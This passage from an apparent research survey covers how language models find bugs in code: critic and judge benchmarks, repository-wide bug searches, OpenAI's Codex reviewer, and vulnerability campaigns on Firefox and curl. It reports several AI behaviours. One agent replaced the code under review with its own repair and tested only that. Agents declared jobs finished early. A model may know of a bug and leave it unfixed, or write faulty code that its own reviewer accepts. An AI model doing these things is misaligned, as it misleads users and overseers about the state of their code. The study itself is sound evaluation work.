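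The hardest test of written findings comes from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), which evaluated CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model reviews code that another company's model wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python problems. Dong counted a solution as buggy if it passed the tests shown to Haiku but failed a larger hidden set. This gave 110 natural bugs, to which Dong added 150 solutions that passed both sets. The critic model, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the specification, the visible tests and the code. It labeled each finding blocking or advisory, and a bug counted as caught only if the critic blocked the code.

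A single reading caught 10.7% of the bugs. When Dong ran eight independent readings and counted a bug as caught if the critic blocked the code in any of them, recall rose to 30.0%, but the critic also blocked 16.0% of the correct solutions at least once. The eighth reading still added about two percentage points to recall.

Recall is much lower than on the Verilog modules because every bug here had already survived one round of tests, which removes the easy ones, and because the specification left some of the behaviour open. After the results were in, two language models reviewed 57 bugs that the first three groups of critics had never flagged. They judged that in 44 of these cases the specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected, so a reader of the specification could not have known that the code was wrong.

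Measured recall also depends on which findings count. Dong tried a stronger model from Anthropic, the company whose model had written the code. Its recall over eight readings was about 4%, counting only findings it graded as serious enough to block the code. When Dong counted advisory findings too, the model flagged 59% of the buggy solutions and 34% of the sound ones. Some of those findings may concern something other than the bug, so 59% may overstate recall.

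### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models did clearly better than other models on CodeJudgeBench. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained specifically as a judge averaged 56.4%. But those two models differ in much more than reasoning. Mahmud ran Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same 228 modules with and without extended thinking, and it scored 97.4% both times. That score left little room for improvement, and the model already wrote several hundred tokens per answer without extended thinking.

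The evidence on whether reasoning helps models locate bugs is mixed. On Xu and colleagues' C programs, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ranked the fault first in 110 cases and its non-reasoning model V3 did so in 107, but V3 ranked slightly more faults in the top five. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked one more fault first than the reasoning model o3 did, though o3 beat every other model on the other two sets of programs. Xiao and colleagues found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and not others.

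For models that answer briefly, the timing of the reasoning mattered more. Mahmud's standard prompt required the verdict before the reason. In 15 answers, the reasoning then led to the opposite verdict. Gemma 4, for instance, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical operation. When Mahmud asked for a step-by-step check before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Changing only the order added 8 points on average for the three models that had gained most. When the verdict still came first, asking for a step-by-step check tripled the length of the answers but did not improve accuracy.

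Part of the gain came from calling code buggy less often. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers were typically about twice as long as its right ones, presumably because the modules it misjudged were harder.

A code completion tool with no reasoning step resembles a model given the verdict-first prompt, since it commits to the next line before writing out any check of the previous one. Mahmud did not test completion, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests one way a model could build on a bug that it would find if it reasoned first.

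### Order, names and hints

Many models change their answer when the two candidate programs swap places, which a model judging only what the code does would not do. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the working program came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. In Mahmud's version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B switched its choice when the order changed on 20 of 114 pairs, while several stronger models never did.

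Haroon and colleagues took faults that a model had located correctly, changed the surrounding code without altering the program's behaviour, and had the same model look for the faults again. It missed them in 78% of cases. Some of these misses may be due to chance, because a model that guessed a line correctly once will often guess differently the next time, even on the same program. Average accuracy was 29% with misleading variable names, 26% with misleading comments and 20% with added code that never runs, but these averages include several small models that were weak to begin with.

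A model can judge the same code differently when the request is worded differently. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that models judging code were highly sensitive to cues in the prompt, such as claims about where the code came from. Dong added one sentence to the critic's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests do not cover. The critic then flagged 25 of 56 buggy solutions instead of 10. It also seemed to flag more sound code, though how much more is uncertain. In a test on scientific code, Dong gave the critic only the step that the code had to perform as the task, instead of the whole research problem. The critic then flagged 36% of the sound programs instead of 69%, but its recall also fell, from 88% to 73%.

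*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reported that models rejected many more correct programs when the prompt required an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models on 424 correct and 612 buggy programs in Python and Java. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They missed about 1% of the bugs with either prompt.

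Telling models that code is right or wrong has had uneven effects. Farrag cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty, and one by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference. In Farrag's own experiment, giving models the real results of running the specification's examples lowered false rejection by only 1.5 points.

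### What sound code adds to the test

If 50 of 1,000 functions are buggy, and a model flags 90% of the buggy ones and 10% of the sound ones, it flags 45 buggy functions and 95 sound ones. Only about 32% of its flags are correct.

At the measured error rates, about 74% of Claude Haiku 5.5's flags on the same 1,000 functions would be right, but only 8% of GPT-4.1's, although GPT-4.1 misses fewer bugs. For CrossAudit with eight readings, the figure would be about 9%. The real rates would vary with the code.

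A test made only of buggy code cannot show whether a model can tell buggy code from correct code, because a model that calls everything buggy gets a perfect score. Localization tests are somewhat better, since a model that picks the right line out of 250 must be able to tell that line from the others. But Haroon and colleagues' prompt says that the code produces incorrect output, and Xu and colleagues' prompt describes a student whose program fails its tests. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) explicitly limits its line ranking to programs already known to be wrong. In all three, the model never has to decide whether anything is wrong, which it would have to do before repairing code unasked.

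Including correct programs in a benchmark helps only if they really are correct. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs and found defects in 79 of them, some of which appear only at extreme numeric values. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. Many of the apparent false alarms were therefore correct reports of natural bugs that the benchmark's makers had overlooked.

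Farrag also ran the repairs that the models proposed, which gives some idea of what would happen if the models applied them. The repairs passed the tests 93% of the time when the model had correctly rejected a buggy program, but 29% of them failed the tests or did not run when the rejected program still counted as correct after the relabelling. A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra did no better at leaving correct code alone. It caught every bug in its part of the test but rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct. It could run the code it was reviewing, but in 168 of the 171 sessions in which it used commands, it first replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair.

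## Searches of whole repositories without a bug report

Haroon and colleagues planted their bugs in programs of about 250 lines and gave the model the whole program at once. A working project is usually far larger and is kept in a repository, which stores hundreds or thousands of files and the history of their changes. Most tests of coding agents on repositories begin with an issue, a user's report of what went wrong, and measure whether the agent can fix it. Four benchmarks published between August and November 2026 omit the report. The agent is instructed to find bugs but gets no description of them, and only some of the prompts specify where to look. It has to choose what to read or try, work out what the software is supposed to do, and decide when it has searched enough.

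### Known bugs from a project's later history

These benchmarks get their known bugs from later fixes. If a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) fixed a bug in June, and the faulty code was already there in January, the January version contains a known natural bug.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists bugs that were present on 1 January 2025 in 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. To find them, the researchers went through each project's next 18 months of commits, the saved sets of changes that make up its history. Of 13,254 commits, 4,296 fixed bugs, and language models split those into 4,763 separate bugs. The researchers dropped any bug whose code they could not trace back to the 1 January version, or that a later change had introduced. Removing duplicates left 2,457. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand, they rejected 12,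 so the list contains some errors.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 4,068 bugs in 100 repositories and 22 programming languages. It uses a past version of each repository that contained many known bugs at once. The agent has to fix the bugs as well as find them. A bug counts as resolved if its hidden tests pass and the project's existing tests still pass.

They also kept only what they call discoverable bugs, where a reader could infer the correct behaviour from the repository, such as from its documentation or existing tests. Three language models had to agree that a bug was discoverable, which removed 40% of the candidates. Four human reviewers then checked 50 of the remaining bugs, and for 49 of them at least three reviewers agreed at first reading that the bug was discoverable. This filter matters because most of the missed bugs Dong examined concerned behaviour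 that the specification left open.

*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the search easier by giving the agent a list of the files that the real fix changed. The prompt describes six broad categories of bug and warns the agent not to stop after the first one.

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one bug from each of 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the application with a browser, and a one-sentence request that names an area of the product.

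| Benchmark | What the agent knows | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE, Paina and colleagues | Which files to audit in each session | A report matches a bug that maintainers later fixed | 20.8% of bugs |
| SWE-sweep, Lieret and colleagues | That the repository contains discoverable bugs | Hidden tests for the bug pass | 4.7% of bugs |
| Active-SWE, Li and colleagues | Which files the real fix changed | All tests for the task pass | 20.0% of tasks |
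| SWEeper-Bench, Yao and colleagues | Which area of the product to test | The bug is gone from the running application and nearby features still work | 59.0% of tasks |

The scores in the last column are not comparable with one another. SWEeper-Bench scores models on one bug per application, chosen so that any user would agree it needs fixing. SWE-sweep scores them on every known bug in a repository, up to 239.

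### One session for a whole repository

Paina and colleagues needed a way to tell whether an agent's report and a maintainer's fix concerned the same bug, since the two rarely use the same words. Their method first compares every report with every known bug in the same repository on six measures, such as overlapping line numbers and similar descriptions, and keeps any pair that passes the threshold on at least one. Gemini 3.5 Flash then uses both descriptions to classify whether fixing one bug would also fix the other. For example, a report that `-=` reverses the sign of a balance would match a record that deposits lower the balance, because changing the operator would fix both. In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the method found about 98% of them, and about 99% of the matches it reported were correct.

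The researchers first simply asked an agent to audit each repository, and it stopped after a handful of reports for each one. Across all 20 projects, Claude Sonnet 5 filed 86 reports and found 0.6% of the known bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, filed 65 and found 0.9%.

To find more bugs, the researchers divided the 4,468 source files into 740 passes, each run in a fresh session. They gave each of the most complex files its own pass and grouped the rest into batches of up to about 60,000 tokens. The prompt for each pass contained the full text of its files, a summary of the project and excerpts from related code elsewhere. The researchers also asked for every plausible bug, including speculative ones, and told the models that someone else would filter the reports later. Recall rose to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 7.6% for Luna.

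Most of that gain came from dividing up the files. With the same 740 passes but a minimal prompt that only listed the files, recall was already 5.3% for Sonnet 5 and 5.8% for Luna. The models and code were the same as in the plain audit, but the agents did much more work, and the passes cost about five times as much for Sonnet 5 and about eighteen times as much for Luna. Nothing had prevented the agents from doing that work in the plain audit, but they stopped on their own before doing it.

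The agents in SWE-sweep also stopped early. Lieret and colleagues asked them to fix all the discoverable bugs and allowed 1,000 steps and 12 hours per repository. No run used more than 648 steps or 5.5 hours, and every run ended because the agent declared the job done. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 1.3%. Sol did better in smaller repositories, resolving 13.4% of the bugs in those with under 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with over 500,000.

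Li and colleagues varied the size of the search directly. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resolved 15.0% of a set of tasks when its list of files contained only those that the real fix had changed. Adding five more files made no difference. The model resolved 10.0% with twenty more files and 2.5% with every source file in the repository.

Stronger models and more reasoning help find more bugs. In PROBE, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort reached the best recall, 20.8%, by filing 8,285 reports at a cost of $1,185. Across all the models, recall correlated strongly with the number of reports (0.94), while precision barely changed. From its lowest effort setting to its highest, Luna's recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, but its precision rose only from 6.5% to 7.1%. No model's precision exceeded 8.1%.

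### Real bugs that maintainers left alone

The precision of 8% is mostly due to the short list of known bugs, not to a large number of false alarms. Paina and colleagues estimated from the pace of fixes that maintainers would fix between about 5,200 and 9,400 of the snapshot's bugs within five to ten years. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26% to 47%, because only the 2,457 bugs that maintainers had already fixed would count as matches.

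To check whether the reports that matched no known bug were right, the researchers sampled 100 reports from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of language models. To confirm a report, the panel had to show the bug happening on a realistic input. It judged 85% of all the sampled reports valid, and 84% of those that matched no known bug. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 had between 64% and 73% of their reports confirmed, and the other six models had between 89% and 95%.

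The 85% figure is probably a little too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both gave a definite answer, they agreed on 93% of the reports, but in all nine disagreements the panel had accepted a report that the researcher rejected. The panel also accepted 35 of the 43 reports that the researcher was unsure about. Counting only definite verdicts, the researcher accepted 75% of the reports and the panel accepted 86%, so by either measure most of the reports described real bugs.

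They were just different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. The researchers sorted everything into 33 types, and these are some of the largest gaps:

| Type of bug | Share of agents' reports | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Legal boundary value not handled, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No branch for a kind of input the program supports | 7.7% | 18.0% |
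| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Entry missing from a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The `-=` in the running-balance function belongs in the first row. A careful reader can find such a bug by asking what the line computes. A missing branch or table entry leaves no faulty line, so to notice it a reader has to think of an input that the code never mentions. Maintainers also have users, while the agents mainly read code. Of the bugs maintainers fixed, 10.8% appeared only in a particular environment, such as one version of an operating system, compared with 4.7% of the agents' reports. Another 3.8% needed somebody to use the program or look at its output, compared with 0.7% of the agents' reports.

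Current models also tend to miss the same bugs. Another model found a known bug 87% of the time if GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of the time if Luna had never found it. Chance still plays some part. A second Luna run repeated on average only 57% of the first run's reports, and five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the known bugs, against about 16% for a single run.

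So the best agent's 20.8% is not the share of all bugs that it can recognise. The scoring also favours agents that attempt more fixes. Lieret and colleagues had language models count how many distinct bugs each agent had tried to fix in SWE-sweep, whether or not the bug was on the list. Sol had attempted roughly 4,000 and Claude Opus 5 about 390. Their scores correspond to about 190 and 50 known bugs, so Opus scored far lower even though its attempts hit a known bug nearly three times as often as Sol's.

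### Where agents lose a bug on the way to a fix

Yao and colleagues reproduced each bug in SWEeper-Bench by hand and kept only those that an ordinary user would encounter and object to, which avoids much of the argument about which bugs matter. After the agent finishes, a second agent opens the repaired application in a browser and follows one set of written instructions to check the target bug and another to check nearby features. This checker was accurate to within one percentage point on versions whose status the researchers knew.

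Grok 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor, passed 59.0% of the tasks, the most of any of the 15 agents. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed 56.5%, and nine agents passed fewer than half. To find out where the others went wrong, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to assess how far the agent had got from the record of each run. The browser tests determined whether it had reached the last two stages.

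| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that passed the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature with the bug | 75.4% | |
| Identified the buggy behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Found the cause in the code | 43.8% | 88% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

A third of the agents that reached the right feature never identified what was wrong with it. Some did not carry out the action that triggers the failure. In a task on the question-and-answer site Answer, Grok 4.6 accepted and reverted answers but never opened a question through its short link, where the bug was.

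Other agents saw the failure, but not all of them fixed it. Focalboard is a project-board tool, and in the buggy version a board that one user shares with another never appears in the second user's sidebar. Seeing this takes nine steps and two accounts. The researchers looked closely at four agents on this task, and all four had reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5 considered it and concluded that the behaviour was intended, because the project's existing tests expected no update to the sidebar.

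Relying on tests, as Opus 5 did, is usually sensible. When Lieret and colleagues had an agent look for evidence of what the code in SWE-sweep should do, it cited an existing test for 88% of the bugs. Here, though, relying on tests led Opus 5 to leave a bug that it had seen. Four runs on one task are too few to tell how common this is, but they show that an agent can look for bugs, have one on the screen and still not repair it, either because it decides that nothing is wrong or for reasons that don't appear in its output.

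Small details of the request also affected what the agents tried. The normal prompt tells them to test the application in a browser, as a user would, and with that prompt Luna and GLM 5.3 used a browser on all 200 tasks. When the researchers removed the instruction, Luna used a browser on 2 tasks and GLM on 6, and they mostly read code and ran commands instead. GLM's pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, and Luna's from 42.0% to 39.5%. The edit also removed the line saying that a browser was installed, so the agents may not have known they had one.

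### The same bugs with a description

Yao and colleagues then gave five of the agents the same tasks with a description of the bug instead of the open-ended request. The agents' pass rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to between 96.0% and 96.5%. The weakest of the five, GPT-5.6 Terra, went from 35.0% to 96.0%.

So the agents could repair nearly all of these bugs. However, the detailed description reveals much of the answer. For Focalboard, the open-ended request was to find and fix issues in board sharing and membership. The detailed one specifies that sharing a board should also put it in the new member's default sidebar category, and the actual fix is a call to a function that does so. An agent with this description no longer has to trigger the failure or decide whether it is a failure, and already has most of the diagnosis. But 88% of the runs that had identified the buggy behaviour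 unaided went on to find the cause, so help with diagnosis can explain only a small part of the jump.

Lieret and colleagues varied the amount of help in smaller steps. They gave two models different amounts of information on 20 of their repositories, which contained 684 bugs, and measured the share of bugs the models resolved.

| Information given to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
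| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files that the real fixes changed | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line numbers that the real fixes changed | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The users' original reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Reports and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Reports and line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The comparison between the fourth row and the last is perhaps the most informative in any of these studies. In both, the agent deals with one bug at a time and knows which lines the fix changed. Sol resolved 39.2% of the bugs without the report and 87.3% with it. For nearly half of the bugs, Sol could write the repair when it had the report but did not work out what was wrong without it, even when told to find a bug in those lines. The difficulty of searching a large repository probably doesn't explain these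 failures, because Sol had almost nothing left to search.

Some of that gap may be unfair to the model, because hidden tests sometimes check a detail that can be determined from a user's report but not from the repository. In a stricter check, a language model flagged about 12% of the SWE-sweep bugs as possibly having this problem. Even if all of those cases were unfair, most of the gap would remain.

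Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on a subset of their tasks. Three models resolved 57% to 59% of these tasks when given the original bug report, and 17% to 26% when given only the list of files to review. Even with the reports, the models left about 40% of the tasks unsolved, so the 96% in SWEeper-Bench looks like the favourable end of the range. SWEeper-Bench's makers wrote clear bug descriptions for the benchmark, whereas users' reports are often vague or incomplete.

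In all of these comparisons, the agents found fewer bugs as the request became less specific, even though every agent had been told to look for bugs. Many also had good reason to expect one, because SWEeper-Bench does not accept an empty patch and Active-SWE's prompt warns that the files may contain several critical failures. Agents in Foresight-SWE are not told to look for bugs or given any such hint that bugs exist.

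Ordinary work gives an agent more guidance than a search of a whole repository, because a request to add a feature or finish a function directs it to particular files and often describes what the code should do. Sol's 4.7% score across SWE-sweep therefore understates how often it would notice a bug in a function it was editing. The 39.2% it reached when given the line numbers is a better guide, although even then it had been told to look for a bug.

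## Code review and vulnerability discovery in real use

Agents searching a repository did better when Lieret and colleagues told them which lines to examine. Code review directs a model in much the same way. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits the proposed changes as a pull request, and a reviewer checks them before they enter the project. The changed lines give the reviewer a small area to start from, and the programmer's response is some indication of whether the comments were useful.

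### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two of the models behind OpenAI's coding agent. Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff (the list of changed lines), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This makes reviews fast, but if a change alters what a function returns, the diff won't show the other files that rely on the old behaviour. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training for review improved the results further.

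CriticGPT had raised many false alarms, and Trębacz and colleagues thought developers would simply stop using a noisy reviewer. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. In their account, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive, and the reviewer should make it as large as possible:

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.*

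Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. The break-even point is 37.5%. A comment about a typo that saves only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it takes 10 minutes.

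A reviewer that follows this rule will sometimes detect a probable bug and not report it. Developers can instruct it to report anywhere from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. A clean review is therefore weak evidence that the model found nothing suspicious. The same reasoning applies to a model working on another task, where an interruption probably disrupts the user more than a comment in a review they were expecting.

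### Comments, code changes and real bugs

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud. The author changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The 36% is a share of pull requests and the 46% is a share of comments, so multiplying them does not give the share of Codex's pull requests that contained a bug.

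A code change made in response to a review comment is an imperfect sign that the comment found a real bug. Code authors may follow a suggestion because it makes the code tidier or because arguing would take longer, and they may ignore a correct comment or postpone the fix. Trębacz and colleagues note that code authors often used Codex to make the changes, so the model may sometimes have helped carry out its own suggestions.

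The wording and timing of a comment probably matter too. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 older AI review tools on GitHub. Changes were more likely to follow comments that were concise, contained a snippet of code, or came from a review that a developer had triggered manually. A snippet is easy to apply even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong, and a developer who has just asked for a review is presumably more willing to act on it.

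Asking experts to grade the comments doesn't fully solve the problem. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had also initially dismissed comments on their own code, and in some cases took an hour of investigation to discover that the reviewer was right. A better measure would be how many bugs still turn up after review. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, but it gives no figure, and other changes in how its engineers work could have contributed.

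The researchers also measured recall directly. They took issues that an earlier review model had flagged and people had verified, and varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use to find them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues. More tokens mostly improved its calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) and reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently lower on code that Codex had written than on human code, and it fell faster as the token limit shrank. One possible reason, as with Mahmud's circuit designs, is that a model's own mistakes are in code it generated to look right. Since the earlier reviewer had already found every issue tested, the recall figures leave out any bugs that both reviewers would miss.

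### The same model as writer and reviewer

The Codex generator and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. When the reviewer correctly identifies a bug in a pull request that Codex wrote, the model has shown that it can find the bug on request, though it submitted the code with the bug in it. Even if many of the 46% were changes made as a matter of taste, the volume of reviews makes it very likely that this happens often.

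The reviewer has other advantages over the generator, so the request to review may not explain the difference by itself. Like CriticGPT, the reviewer starts with finished code and can use all its compute to look for faults. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. The review training may also have taught the model checks that it doesn't apply when it writes code.

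Chance could account for some of the catches, since repeated runs of the same model in PROBE found partly different bugs. The generator may also have detected a problem while writing the code and left it unfixed, which the deployment figures can't rule out. To isolate the effect of the request, researchers would have to give the model the same finished code, tools and budget each time and change only whether the prompt asks for a review.

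The generator also introduced these bugs itself. A model that submits code containing its own bug may still repair a flaw it comes across in somebody else's code, so these figures are only indirect evidence about spontaneous repair.

When one model both writes and reviews code, the generator might learn to write faulty code that its own reviewer accepts. Trębacz and colleagues check for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex's code and on human code, and they judge it similarly effective on both. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that comments on Codex's code are slightly worse, or that people are quicker to abandon a pull request they didn't write.

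For a developer, though, the cause may not matter much. OpenAI automatically reviews all its internal pull requests, so an engineer can learn about a bug without asking anyone to look. The request to the model comes from the system instead of the engineer. A company can therefore give its users bug reports they didn't ask for, even if the model doesn't look for bugs of its own accord. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the danger that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

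### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. Searching for vulnerabilities is less like ordinary coding than reviewing pull requests is, but the results are easier to verify, because a model can often prove that it is right by producing an input that makes the program fail.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested AI systems on both finding and patching software flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software in C and Java for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

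These totals pool the discoveries of all seven teams, whose systems used fuzzing as well as language models. Fuzzing is an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to make it fail. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested fuzzing without language models. Under ideal conditions, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer did not, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models.

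For 15 of those 22, the system had received a recent code change containing the flaw, so it did not have to search the whole codebase. A narrower search helped, as it did in SWE-sweep, so the result is somewhat more relevant to a model editing a particular function.

Systems missed some bugs for reasons largely unrelated to recognising them, such as running out of disk space while building large projects or discarding a valid discovery because the failure appeared only on the second run. A few flaws were beyond the models' reasoning ability, including two that required exact cryptographic calculations.

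Repair was less reliable than the patch counts might suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet the planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each flaw and the resulting error report. When people read the patches, they found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong despite passing every automated check. One of these stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The competitors' own accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

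The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues' later analysis lists 25 across ten projects. Eight of the challenges contained no planted flaws and served only as places to look for unplanted ones.

### Firefox

Two bug-finding campaigns in 2026 have counts from the software's maintainers. In the first, early that year, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the web browser Firefox for two weeks and sent 112 reports to its maintainers at Mozilla. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of the bugs were vulnerabilities and that Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity.

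Mozilla then built its own search system and later ran it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

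Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same kind of work, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla credits the improvement to better models and to a better system around them, in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and discards any bug it can't reproduce. The count of 271 therefore reflects both the model and the system around it.

The request was also about as direct as possible. Mozilla summarises its core as telling the model "there is a bug in this part of the code" and asking it to find the bug and build a test. The model works on one file or function at a time. A coding agent that opens the same file to add a feature has not been told to look for bugs, and many of these bugs depend on unusual sequences of events that the new feature would never trigger.

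### curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices use it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the maintainers' verdicts on two scans with Anthropic's models. The first, which Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes, used Mythos in May 2026. The second came from a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results from November.

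| Maintainers' verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The November scan had a precision of 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. The 91% is more relevant to whether models recognise flaws. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The May scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

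The only report that was completely wrong proposed replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the report described.

Outside experts tend to judge findings more generously than maintainers do. On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. The valid findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic regards patches as a slower but more reliable measure, and knew of 629 patches for the 5,087 findings it had reported. Most of the rest may be waiting for a maintainer with time to review them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers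 gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### Code searched and bugs missed

Announcements of these campaigns seldom give the figures needed to estimate recall. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of findings from more than 1,000 open-source projects, but does not give the amount of code searched or estimate what the search missed. TechRadar (2026) reports that the first Firefox campaign searched almost 6,000 files, and Stenberg reports that the May scan of curl covered 178,000 lines.

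The number of missed bugs is unknown even for these two projects. Mozilla says it has not found all the hidden bugs in Firefox. At curl, new reports of suspected problems arrived while Stenberg was still drafting the post about the May scan, and by November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of those came before the scan and others may be in newer code, but the one vulnerability Mythos found in May was probably not the only one in the code at the time.

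## Completion experiments with flawed code in the prompt

Several experiments have a model continue or adapt flawed code without telling it about the flaw. This matches how programmers use completion tools, whereas Mozilla told its model that the code it was reading contained a bug. The experiments from before 2025 used models that are now several generations old, so their pass rates are out of date, but later studies have kept much of their design.

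### Three buggy examples before a new task

OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, includes an early test. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that each give a function's name and a description of what it should do, and leave the model to write the rest. In two versions of the test, the researchers placed three other problems with solutions before each problem. The solutions were all correct in one version, and each contained a subtle bug in the other. A third version had no examples.

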